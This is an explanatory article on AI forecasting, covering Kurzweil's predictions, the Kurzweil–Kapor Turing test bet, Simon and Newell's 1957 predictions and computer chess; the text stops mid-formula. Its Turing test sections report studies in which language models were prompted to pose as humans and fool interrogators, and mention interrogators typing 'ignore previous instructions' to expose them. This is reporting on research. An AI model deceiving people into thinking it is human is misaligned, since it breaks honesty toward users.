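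Kurzweil marked his prediction about eyeglass displays correct because some US Army units used them and a few companies sold them to consumers. He argued that he had never said they would be common. Luu replied that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. The volunteers' rule is harder to apply to this prediction than to the other two. Someone reading in 1999 about everyday life ten years later would probably have imagined ordinary people wearing the glasses, which suggests a rating of "weakly false", but a volunteer who took "used" literally could have rated the prediction true.

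Of these three predictions, Kurzweil counted two as correct, the volunteers one and Luu none, although nobody disputes which products existed. Kurzweil was not always the most generous grader. He had predicted that people would routinely talk to software to get information and do simple business, and in 2010 he called this partly correct, adding that such systems probably wouldn't be ubiquitous for some years. Armstrong, who gave the predictions until the end of 2011 to come true, called it weakly true. By then, Apple had built the voice assistant Siri into the iPhone.

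### The predictions for 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book also described life in 2019, and in 2020 Armstrong organised a second exercise to check those predictions. He split them into 105 statements. Marks came back from 34 people, 24 of whom completed the whole list. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported the breakdown of their 3,078 marks as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

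The combined share of true and weakly true marks fell from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019. Part of the decline comes from a stricter rule. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required a statement to be true in 2019 itself, with no grace period. But assessors who thought a prediction had narrowly missed its date could mark it "weakly false", and over half of the marks were plain "false", so it seems unlikely that two more years would have made many of these predictions true. The simpler explanation is that Kurzweil was predicting twenty years ahead instead of ten.

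Luu objected to how people quoted these percentages, because they are shares of marks, not of predictions. When he looked at the average mark for each statement, only 3 of the 105 were closest to "true", while 32 were closest to "false". But averaging puts a statement that divides the assessors in the middle, even if none of them thinks it belongs there. Because most of the assessors marked the full list, the percentages do describe how a typical assessor judged Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, but they don't mean that 12% of the predictions came true.

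The assessors again volunteered through LessWrong. Several of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jaime Sevilla, are known for their work on forecasting AI, so the low marks probably didn't come mainly from ignorance of technology. But people interested in forecasting may be strict about dates, and no panel from the general public has marked the same list.

Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst. The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality or meeting people through it, and marked all five false. Kurzweil had expected that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, and that projections of people would be good enough to pass for someone physically present. An "all-enveloping tactile environment", in which users could feel a simulated world as well as see it, would be widely available and fully convincing. People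 would use the technology for medical examinations and for sex, and would often prefer virtual sex even when a human partner was nearby.

The prediction with the highest average mark was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second highest was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases stored almost every move they made. Armstrong argued that both are less trivial than they look, because many people in 1999 expected a more utopian future. But neither depends much on computing power growing exponentially, so they do little to support the method behind the 2029 date.

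In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* skimmed the 2019 list and wrote that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Chips were still made of silicon, not carbon nanotubes, but speech recognition had become good and people could use translation apps in ordinary conversation. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted this by extrapolating from the language programs of 1999. This pattern is more encouraging for Kurzweil's 2029 prediction than the overall scores are, because AGI as he defines it is mainly a software problem. But it is one person's impression, and nobody seems to have tested it by scoring the software predictions separately.

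### Were the misses only late?

Kurzweil's main defence is that many of his wrong predictions are off by a few years, whereas his critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries. He makes the point in his film *The Singularity is Near*, in which an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil says that he would then lose his bet with Kapor, but that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

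As of October 2026, some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 have come true late, at least in part. He expected computers to create their own art and music, which Luu thought was barely true in 2019, even on a charitable reading. Image and music generators are now in everyday use. Kurzweil expected people to begin forming deep relationships with automated personalities, and many now do so with companion chatbots. He also expected blind people to wear glasses that describe their surroundings aloud, and deaf people to wear glasses that turn speech into text. Companies now sell both, but most blind and deaf people do not own them.

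Many other predictions for 2019 remain false. The law does not ban people from driving unassisted on highways, and reliable household robots are not everywhere. Paper books are far from obsolete. Nobody sells a convincing tactile environment of the kind Kurzweil described, and nanotubes have not replaced silicon in ordinary chips. Life expectancy in the United States is about 79 years, which is about two years more than in 1999 and more than twenty years less than he predicted.

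Some predictions came true temporarily or for an unrelated reason. Kurzweil had said that most contact between teachers and students would be remote by 2019. This was false that year but became true in many places in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools, so Armstrong told the assessors to ignore the pandemic. The technology for remote lessons had existed for years, but people preferred classrooms and mostly went back to them. The intelligent roads predicted for 2009 may never be built, because engineers have put the sensors and computers in the cars instead.

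These updated verdicts are informal. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used both volunteer exercises to argue that Kurzweil's record was somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", and Luu criticised that reading later that year. Neither asked a new panel to score the predictions. Both wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and no comparable group appears to have scored the 2019 list since.

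A new panel would almost certainly give Kurzweil a higher score. Armstrong noted that many of the predictions, once true, stay true, so the score should rise as long as technology keeps improving. Any forecaster who predicts enough inventions will benefit from this. Lateness is a real defence only if the delays follow a pattern that somebody could use to correct the next prediction.

Armstrong suggested scoring the list again in 2029 and 2039. If most of it is true by 2029, Kurzweil was about ten years too early. If that takes until 2039, progress is running at half the speed he expected. For the prediction he made in 1999 about 2029, a ten-year delay would move the date to 2039, and half speed would move it to 2059.

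So far neither correction fits well. Good image generators reached the public in 2022, three years after Kurzweil's date for computer artists, while the tactile environment he predicted still seems far away. The shorter delay may be a better guide to AGI, since image generators and AGI both depend on learning from data, but it comes from a single success chosen in hindsight. A three-year delay would bring AGI in 2032, and by the standard he used in 2010, Kurzweil could call his 2029 prediction essentially correct.

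## The Turing test bet, and where the 2029 claim stands

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced his test, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the computer from the human after five minutes of questioning. He expected this to require a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day. An ordinary home computer had roughly that much memory in 2000, but apparently nobody had written a program that could do so well in an unrestricted version of the test.

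An interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time, so Turing was describing a machine that people would still catch more often than not. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether interrogators would go wrong as often as they do in a parlour game of telling a man from a woman. He did not propose 70% as the pass mark. Organisers of a later contest nevertheless treated an error rate of 30% as a pass, which made their test much easier than the one Kurzweil had in mind.

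Turing also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People now casually say that a chatbot is thinking, but anyone who says so seriously is still likely to be contradicted.

### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor was the first on Long Bets, a website where the Long Now Foundation records public wagers about the distant future. In *Bet 1* (2002), the two men staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if one does, and otherwise to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded.

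Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies, senses and emotions, and never write most of this knowledge down. A machine that had learned from books would lack this knowledge, and a judge would discover that by asking about ordinary human life. Kurzweil countered that engineers would produce programs that think like a person by reverse-engineering the brain, according to the summary of his case in *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

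Neither argument fits well with what happened. Language models owe little to brain scans, and Kapor seems to have underestimated how much of human life is recorded in writing. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to expose a language model. They suggest this is because people have written so much about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Kapor could still be right about longer conversations, since a judge with two hours can ask for details that few people have written about.

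### How the test would run

Kurzweil (2002) published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee of three people organises each session. One is Kurzweil or his nominee, one is Kapor or his nominee, and the third should hold a position between theirs. The committee appoints three judges and three foils, the humans who compete against the computer. The judges must not know the foils.

Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message, spending two hours with each. With three judges, a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer all try to seem as human as possible, and all may invent a life story.

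The judges then label each of the four candidates human or machine and rank them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). For the computer to pass, at least two of the three judges must label it human, and its median rank must be equal to or higher than the median ranks of at least two foils.

Here is an invented trial in which the first two judges label the computer human and the third labels it a machine:

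| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The computer wins the vote two to one but fails the test because of the ranking, where it needs to match two foils. It ties with Foil A, which counts in its favour, but ranks below Foils B and C. Judges 1 and 2 each mistook a person for the machine, but neither found the computer especially human.

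The chance of winning the vote is easy to calculate if the computer fools each judge with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. It fools exactly two of them with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three with probability *p*³, so

P(win the vote) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is 30%, the level in Turing's forecast, the computer wins the vote about 22% of the time. It wins half the time if *p* is 50%, and about 84% of the time if *p* is 75%. The judges are probably not independent, because they all talk to the same computer and may notice the same flaw. If they always agreed, the chance of winning would be *p*.

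The ranking is harder to pass than the vote, even for a perfect imitation. Suppose the judges know one candidate is a computer but can't tell which, so they rank the four at random and label the lowest one the machine. Each judge then has a 75% chance of labelling the computer human. The computer passes the ranking whenever its median rank is 3 or 4, which happens in half of trials, and in another one in sixteen, when its median is 2 and it ties with enough foils. It would also win the vote in all of those trials, so its chance of passing a trial is 9/16, or about 56%.

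A session consists of at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the computer must pass. If the trials are independent, the perfect imitation would have an 18% chance of passing all three, a 59% chance of passing at least two and a 92% chance of passing at least one. The committee would have to choose one of these thresholds, preferably before the interviews start.

The committee would also have to decide how expert the judges should be, which the rules leave to its "best judgment", and how to interpret the definition of a human. The definition excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, whether through an implant or an external computer. In 2002 this was a precaution against cyborgs, but someone could now read it as excluding everybody who works with a chatbot. A sensible committee would probably just ban the use of AI during the interviews.

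The timing rules favor Kurzweil. He wins the bet if a computer passes at any time before the end of 2029, and a failure in an earlier session would cost him only the price of that session. He or any committee member may call a session before 2029 if they raise the money for it, though the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before a final session in 2029.

### Eugene Goostman

At a contest in June 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. Kevin Warwick, one of the organisers, announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. He acknowledged earlier claims but argued that this contest was different because nobody had fixed the questions or topics in advance. His statement appears in a reply by Kurzweil that the blog Integral Options (2014) reprinted.

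Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported within days that Kurzweil wasn't claiming victory, though he could have tried to collect the $20,000. He had talked to the chatbot and published a transcript to show how poor it was. He said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

Kastrenakes reported in *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed* that the program pretended to be a thirteen-year-old writing in a second language. This helped it a great deal, because a judge could attribute its mistakes to age and its odd phrasing to translation. The disguise would be hard to sustain for two hours, and even if the program had kept fooling a third of judges, it would have won the vote in Kurzweil's bet only about a quarter of the time. Kurzweil's refusal to accept the result as a pass counts in his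 favour, since he stood to gain money and reputation from a loose reading of the test.

### Language models take the test

Language models have done much better than Goostman in a harder version of the game. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two experiments in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then decided which was the person. The games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages.

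The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The 2026 version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, added a third experiment with 205 online workers and 396 games. Each of these games lasted fifteen minutes, with a median of 22 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5.

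The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and included some recent news and facts about the experiment. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also included Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

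The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person:

| System | Prompt | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28 | 42 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17 | 25 | – |
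| Eliza | None | 18 | 27 | 17 |

In the first two experiments, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human, over the real person, in 73% of its games. Students picked it over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time, even though they could ask each other about campus life.

Turing's forecast required interrogators to be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met that standard even with the basic prompt, where interrogators were right in 64% of its games. The forecast has therefore come true about a quarter of a century late, but the threshold was so low that Eliza, a program from 1966, missed it by less than three percentage points among the online workers.

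In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus dismissed the result as largely a matter of tricks. He noted that ChatGPT without the persona lost to Eliza, and he thinks all these programs exploit people's tendency to see intelligence in anything with human mannerisms. His comparison is fair for GPT-4o, though the gap was only about two points. Jones and Bergen reply that a superficial slip can give a model away, but superficial tricks cannot be enough for it to win, because it has to seem more human than the actual person in the other window.

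The reply is only partly convincing, because the human players received no coaching. The researchers concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play a slangy nineteen-year-old. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that Bergen also thinks the models are better at appearing human than at working out what it takes to appear human. This matters less for Kurzweil's bet, because he may provide the computer and the rules don't forbid giving it a carefully written persona.

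None of these results settles the bet, because none came from an official session. The conditions were also much easier for the machine, since judges split fifteen minutes between two conversations, while the bet gives them two hours with each candidate. Llama and Eliza, the only systems in both the short and the long experiments, each did about ten points worse among online workers in the longer games. The samples are small enough that chance could explain either drop, but both are in the direction Kapor would expect.

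The interrogators were also amateurs. They made small talk in 61% of the shorter games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its previous instructions, but few people tried this. A committee could choose judges who know these methods, give them time to try them all, and choose foils who are good at showing that they are human. Repeating the experiments with such people, for an hour or two at a time, would be interesting. The researchers also suggest longer tests and expert interrogators.

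### Three years before the deadline

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have called an official session, and Kapor does not seem to have commented publicly on the bet this year. In May, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* reported, from a conversation Kurzweil had with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, that he still expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and thought the date might even be conservative.

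On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the odds have been close to even. A November 2025 copy of the market *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* lists two questions about whether an AI will pass the bet's version of the test before 2030, and traders gave 52% on one and 55% on the other. These odds are a year old, and the gap between the odds on two nearly identical questions gives an idea of how precise they are.

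A commenter on another Manifold market, *AGI When?*, argued that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet because no one will ever train an AI to deceive people to the extent that the test requires. The commenter also thought that one of the two men might concede without a test. Kurzweil might concede for that reason, or Kapor might concede because he had come to believe that the machines were intelligent enough.

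The argument about lying seems too strong. Jones and Bergen needed only a prompt to make commercial models pretend to be human, and one of the models that passed was Llama, which Meta lets anyone download and retrain. Kurzweil could commission a version of such a model just to win the bet. A better reason for doubt is that the people who could do this work best may not be interested in a $20,000 bet whose proceeds go to charity.

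### Human-level AI by 2029

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that passing the Turing test would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans" (quoted by AI Impacts). Experiments with the test have weakened the link between passing and intelligence. Not knowing something turned out to be one of the best clues that a player was human, so a machine can fail by knowing too much. Jones and Bergen now describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness more than of intelligence.

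People disagree about what passing the Turing test would mean, and even about whether any model has passed. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, distinguishes people who infer from a pass that language models think, people who accept that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed. Other researchers want to drop the comparison with human intelligence. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge research centre, describes an August article in *Science* that calls for rethinking how to evaluate progress in AI. According to the article, the field largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes how people talk about AGI.

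So even if Kurzweil won the bet under the 2002 rules, his broader prediction of an AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can would remain open. The best recent evidence in his favour is probably that AI systems can now do long pieces of work as well as answer questions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has become more confident partly because of agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he now estimates 2028 or 2029, whereas in December 2025 he was still allowing five to ten years.

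Hassabis's date for AGI is almost the same as Kurzweil's, and his definition is similar. But he runs a company that sells AI, and he has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously. His forecast also implies that he rejects Jensen Huang's claim in March that AGI had already arrived. By November the debate had moved on from AGI, and Fortune was asking whether the singularity had begun.

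In April Hassabis had listed what he thought was still missing. Models did not keep learning from new experience as people do, they lost track of information during long tasks, and they could solve hard mathematics yet make elementary errors of logic. Each gap matters under Kurzweil's definition. A person with a degree can start an unfamiliar job and be much better at it after six months, and an AI that could not do this would fail to meet "any cognitive task", however well it did in examinations. The gaps are a reason to doubt Kurzweil's "certainly", but not a strong reason to rule out 2029, because companies are working hard on all three and three years is a long time at the current pace.

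Forecasts that use other definitions give a wide range of dates. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two or three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). That implies 2027 or early 2028, but "almost all" allows exceptions that Kurzweil's "any" does not. Forecasters on the website Metaculus have recently favoured the early 2030s on a stricter question. It requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on examinations and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. Assembling the car requires robotics, which Kurzweil's definition leaves out.

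AI researchers as a group have expected a longer wait. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 of them, the combined answers gave an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. This standard is much harder to meet than Kurzweil's, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The survey is also three years old, which matters when someone as well informed as Hassabis has moved his dates by several years within a single year.

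Allowing for differences in definition, Kurzweil's date is no longer unusual, but his confidence still is. Metaculus forecasters put a later date on a harder event, the Manifold traders gave about even odds on a narrower one, and Hassabis gives a range of years, whereas Kurzweil gives a latest possible date.

Kurzweil could also be right about AGI and lose the bet. A session takes at least three trials, which add up to at least 72 hours of interviews. Before it can start, the committee has to recruit judges and foils and agree on detailed rules. If a laboratory builds the first AGI in December 2029, Kapor will probably win because there will be no time to test it.

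## Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions and the chess championship

Kurzweil's deadline is still three years away, but a famous earlier set of predictions ran out in 1967. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, made them on 14 November 1957 in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with his collaborator Allen Newell, and Simon and Newell (1958) published the text as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years:

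1. a digital computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value";
4. psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

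All four predictions have a clear date, unlike most predictions of the time. None has a probability or a named judge, and only the chess prediction is about an event that people outside the field could easily recognise.

### Why ten years seemed enough

The address distinguished well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has an ill-structured problem, because he is looking for words and has no procedure for finding them. Computers had so far handled only well-structured problems. Simon and Newell believed they had found a way to tackle ill-structured ones with heuristics, rules of thumb that point a search in a promising direction without guaranteeing success.

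Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw. It looked for proofs by comparing its current state with the goal and choosing steps that reduced the difference. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957: When machines that think, learn and create arrived* (2020) describe other work Simon could point to. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina.

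Chess programs were also improving quickly. In 1956 a program written at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board. A year later Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on the full board.

Simon and Newell thought people solved problems with the same sort of heuristics as their programs, so the programs already had the ingredients of human thought and would need only more of them to solve harder problems. In 1958 they wrote that the theorem and music predictions required "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining the terms. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

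Newell had already given a reason for caution in 1955, when he wrote that the mechanisms he was proposing for chess were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. People who knew chess well were less impressed than people who knew computers. One person who knew chess, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". A Soviet specialist in cybernetics, by contrast, called ten years a conservative estimate.

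The Logic Theorist's success was also weaker evidence than it looked. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics. Imitating a human problem-solver was not the best way to use a computer, at least for this task.

### Theorems, music and psychology

By November 1967 no computer had proved an important new theorem. The best-known candidate was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The usual school proof draws an extra line, but this one compares the triangle with its mirror image. According to Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, it came from working by hand through rules that Marvin Minsky had proposed for a program nobody had yet written. Later retellings credited a computer with inventing the proof. The Greek mathematician Pappus had already found it around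 the year 300.

A more serious candidate is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, but they devised the argument themselves. In 1996 a program by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s, and found the proof itself after about eight days of searching. This fits the word "prove" in the prediction much better, though whether the theorem is "important" is debatable. Since 2025, AI systems have also written complete proofs of open problems, including some posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with far less human guidance.

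The word "discover" is still ambiguous. If it means finding a proof, McCune's program did so 29 years late. If the computer must also think of the statement it proves, neither the four-colour theorem nor the Robbins problem counts, because people had posed both. People also posed the statements in many recent AI proofs. Mathematicians take years to agree that a new theorem is important, so nobody can yet give a firm date for the stricter version of the prediction.

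The music prediction was arguably close to true when Simon made it. He told his audience that a competent judge had found the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting". The prediction required critics, not just one judge, to find "considerable aesthetic value", which is a higher standard, though not by a measurable amount. In 1965, within the ten years, the teenage Kurzweil went on the television show *I've Got a Secret* to demonstrate a computer that composed music, but it was not a critical success.

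David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence is a better candidate. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook one of its pieces for Bach. Still, an imitation can fool listeners without having much value of its own, and Cope chose which pieces to present. Critics who know that a computer wrote a piece may also mark it down for that reason, and Simon and Newell didn't specify whether the critics should know.

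The date was clearly wrong for psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies and found that it had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969, although its co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to the new approach. The center's computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, and 56 of those hours went to debugging and maintenance. Psychologists did not widely adopt the idea of the mind as a computer until the late 1970s, once they had small computers in their own laboratories.

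The second half of the prediction is broad enough to affect whether it came true in later decades. A psychologist who describes memory as storage and retrieval could be making a qualitative statement about a program without having written one. On that reading, much research on reasoning and memory qualifies by about 1980. But "most theories in psychology" would also have to include theories of personality, social behaviour and mental illness, few of which take this form. Simon held that a program which simulates thought is a psychological theory in the same way that a set of differential equations is a theory in physics, and he rejected the idea that this was a metaphor.

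Chess has the clearest outcome. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, but the match was not for a title, and Kasparov had broken with the international federation, which recognised Anatoly Karpov as champion. A strict reader could therefore date the milestone to 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, who had just reunited the two titles. No computer has held the championship, which is reserved for people. Simon and Newell made an exception for such a rule, and the sensible reading is that a computer had to be strong enough to win the title.

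| Prediction | True by November 1967? | Date on a generous reading | Date on a strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | No | 1997 | 2006 |
| Important new theorem | No | 1976 | Not before 2025 |
| Music that critics value | Probably not | 1990s | Disputed |
| Most psychological theories | No | About 1980, for research on thinking | Not yet |

### Dreyfus and the chess programs of the 1960s

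Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made the first sustained attack on the predictions two years before they were due. He wrote it for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Newell had also worked. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960 and had not improved since. He added that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

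Dreyfus thought the programs' weakness was how they chose what to examine. He quoted a player who first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then worked through the possible moves, which he called "counting out". The player had noticed the rook through a vague awareness of the whole board, without checking every piece. A program could only count out, and the number of possibilities in chess grows too fast to examine them all. Dreyfus argued that any heuristic that cut the number down enough would sometimes discard the best move.

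In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt and Donald Eastlake. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting anything.

He was right about that sentence, and the comment quoted him unfairly. But Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. The rest of the paper does make claims about the future. It puts chess in a class of activities that digital computers could not master by enumeration, suggests that computers were near the limit of what they could do, and says that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". Dreyfus later maintained that he had never called AI's goals impossible.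 Armstrong and colleagues give this little weight because the 1965 text strongly implies a limit, though they also credit him with foreseeing many of the field's difficulties.

Papert also defended Simon against Dreyfus's charge that Newell, Shaw and Simon had kept quiet about their program's weakness. Dreyfus himself quoted a 1963 article in which the three called the existing programs "mediocre". Papert's best criticism was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

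None of this rescued the chess prediction. Mac Hack entered amateur tournaments in Massachusetts in 1967 and lost more games than it won. Its rating was roughly 1,400 to 1,500, over a thousand points below that of the world champion, Tigran Petrosian. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is *d* points weaker can expect to score

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For *d* = 1,000 this gives about 0.003, or one point in roughly 300 games. Dreyfus had been beaten by a real chess program, but it was nowhere near the championship.

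### Levy's bet

In 1968 some leading AI researchers made another ten-year prediction about chess. John McCarthy of Stanford lost a friendly game to David Levy, the 23-year-old Scottish champion, at a party given by the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie. McCarthy said a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet £500 that none would. That was more than half his yearly salary of £895, according to *The History of Computer Chess, Part 5: Levy's Bet*. Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California later joined McCarthy and Michie, which raised the total to £1,250.

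Beating Levy was a much easier target than the one Simon and Newell had set. He became an international master the year after the bet, a title well below world champion. The bet would also be settled by a match against a named opponent, so the result didn't depend on how "champion" was defined.

Levy wrote in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* that until 1977 no program was good enough to make a formal challenge worthwhile. He played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, which ran on a CDC Cyber 176, one of the fastest computers of the day. Levy drew the first game, won the next two and lost the fourth. The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the final score as 3½–1½. Levy reported in a letter, reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, that McCarthy, Michie and Papert all paid promptly.

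By 1968 the researchers had more than ten years of experience with chess programs, and they made a more modest prediction than Simon had. They were still too optimistic, but less wrong than he was. Chess 4.7 scored one and a half points against Levy, whereas the programs of 1967 would have been lucky to draw with a champion.

### Kurzweil's forecast and Kasparov's defeat

Experts then became too cautious. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. Within about five years, two machines from Carnegie Mellon University, Hitech and Deep Thought, had beaten grandmasters. Simon and Newell were still on the staff of Carnegie Mellon, which had grown out of the institute where they made their prediction.

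Kurzweil forecast in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would be world champion by 2000. He allowed ten years, as Simon and Newell had, and was right three years early. The forecast was easier to make in 1990, because the best machines were already competing with grandmasters and played better as they got faster. Still, others who saw the same progress got it wrong, so he deserves credit for the date. His prediction of AGI by 2029 has less evidence behind it, because general intelligence has no rating scale to measure how much machines still need to improve.

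Deep Thought's designers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. In February 1996 it won its first game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told his students that year that it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best players. Kasparov lost the rematch the following May by 3½–2½. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), McDermott admitted that he and many others had been wrong. His forecast was too pessimistic only a year before Deep Blue's victory, although he had far better evidence than Simon and Newell, whose prediction had been too optimistic by thirty years.

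### How Deep Blue won

A chess program of this kind builds a tree of possible moves and replies. It scores each position at the end of the tree, then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best option. Papert put the average number of legal moves in a chess position at about 30, compared with 7 in checkers. Looking *n* half-moves ahead therefore means examining up to 30ⁿ positions, or 729 million for *n* = 6.

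Deep Blue reduced this number with a method called alpha-beta search. Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game level, then considers a second move and finds a reply that would win the program's queen. It can drop the second move without checking other replies, since none could make that move better than the first. Alpha-beta search gives the same answer as examining the whole tree to the same depth. If the program looks at good moves first, the method cuts the effective number of branches to about the square root of the original, which for chess is √30, or about 5.5.

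Deep Blue also used 480 chips designed only for chess, which generated moves and scored positions directly in their circuits. HackerNoon's *Machines that play: Deep Blue* puts the 1996 version at 50 to 100 million positions a second, and the 1997 version was faster. At 100 million a second, a machine examines 1.8 × 10¹⁰ positions in three minutes. That is enough to look about 7 half-moves ahead with 30 branches at each step, or nearly 15 with 5 branches. In practice, Deep Blue used part of its search to follow checks, captures and other forcing moves much further than the rest.

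The scores came from an evaluation function, which is essentially a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

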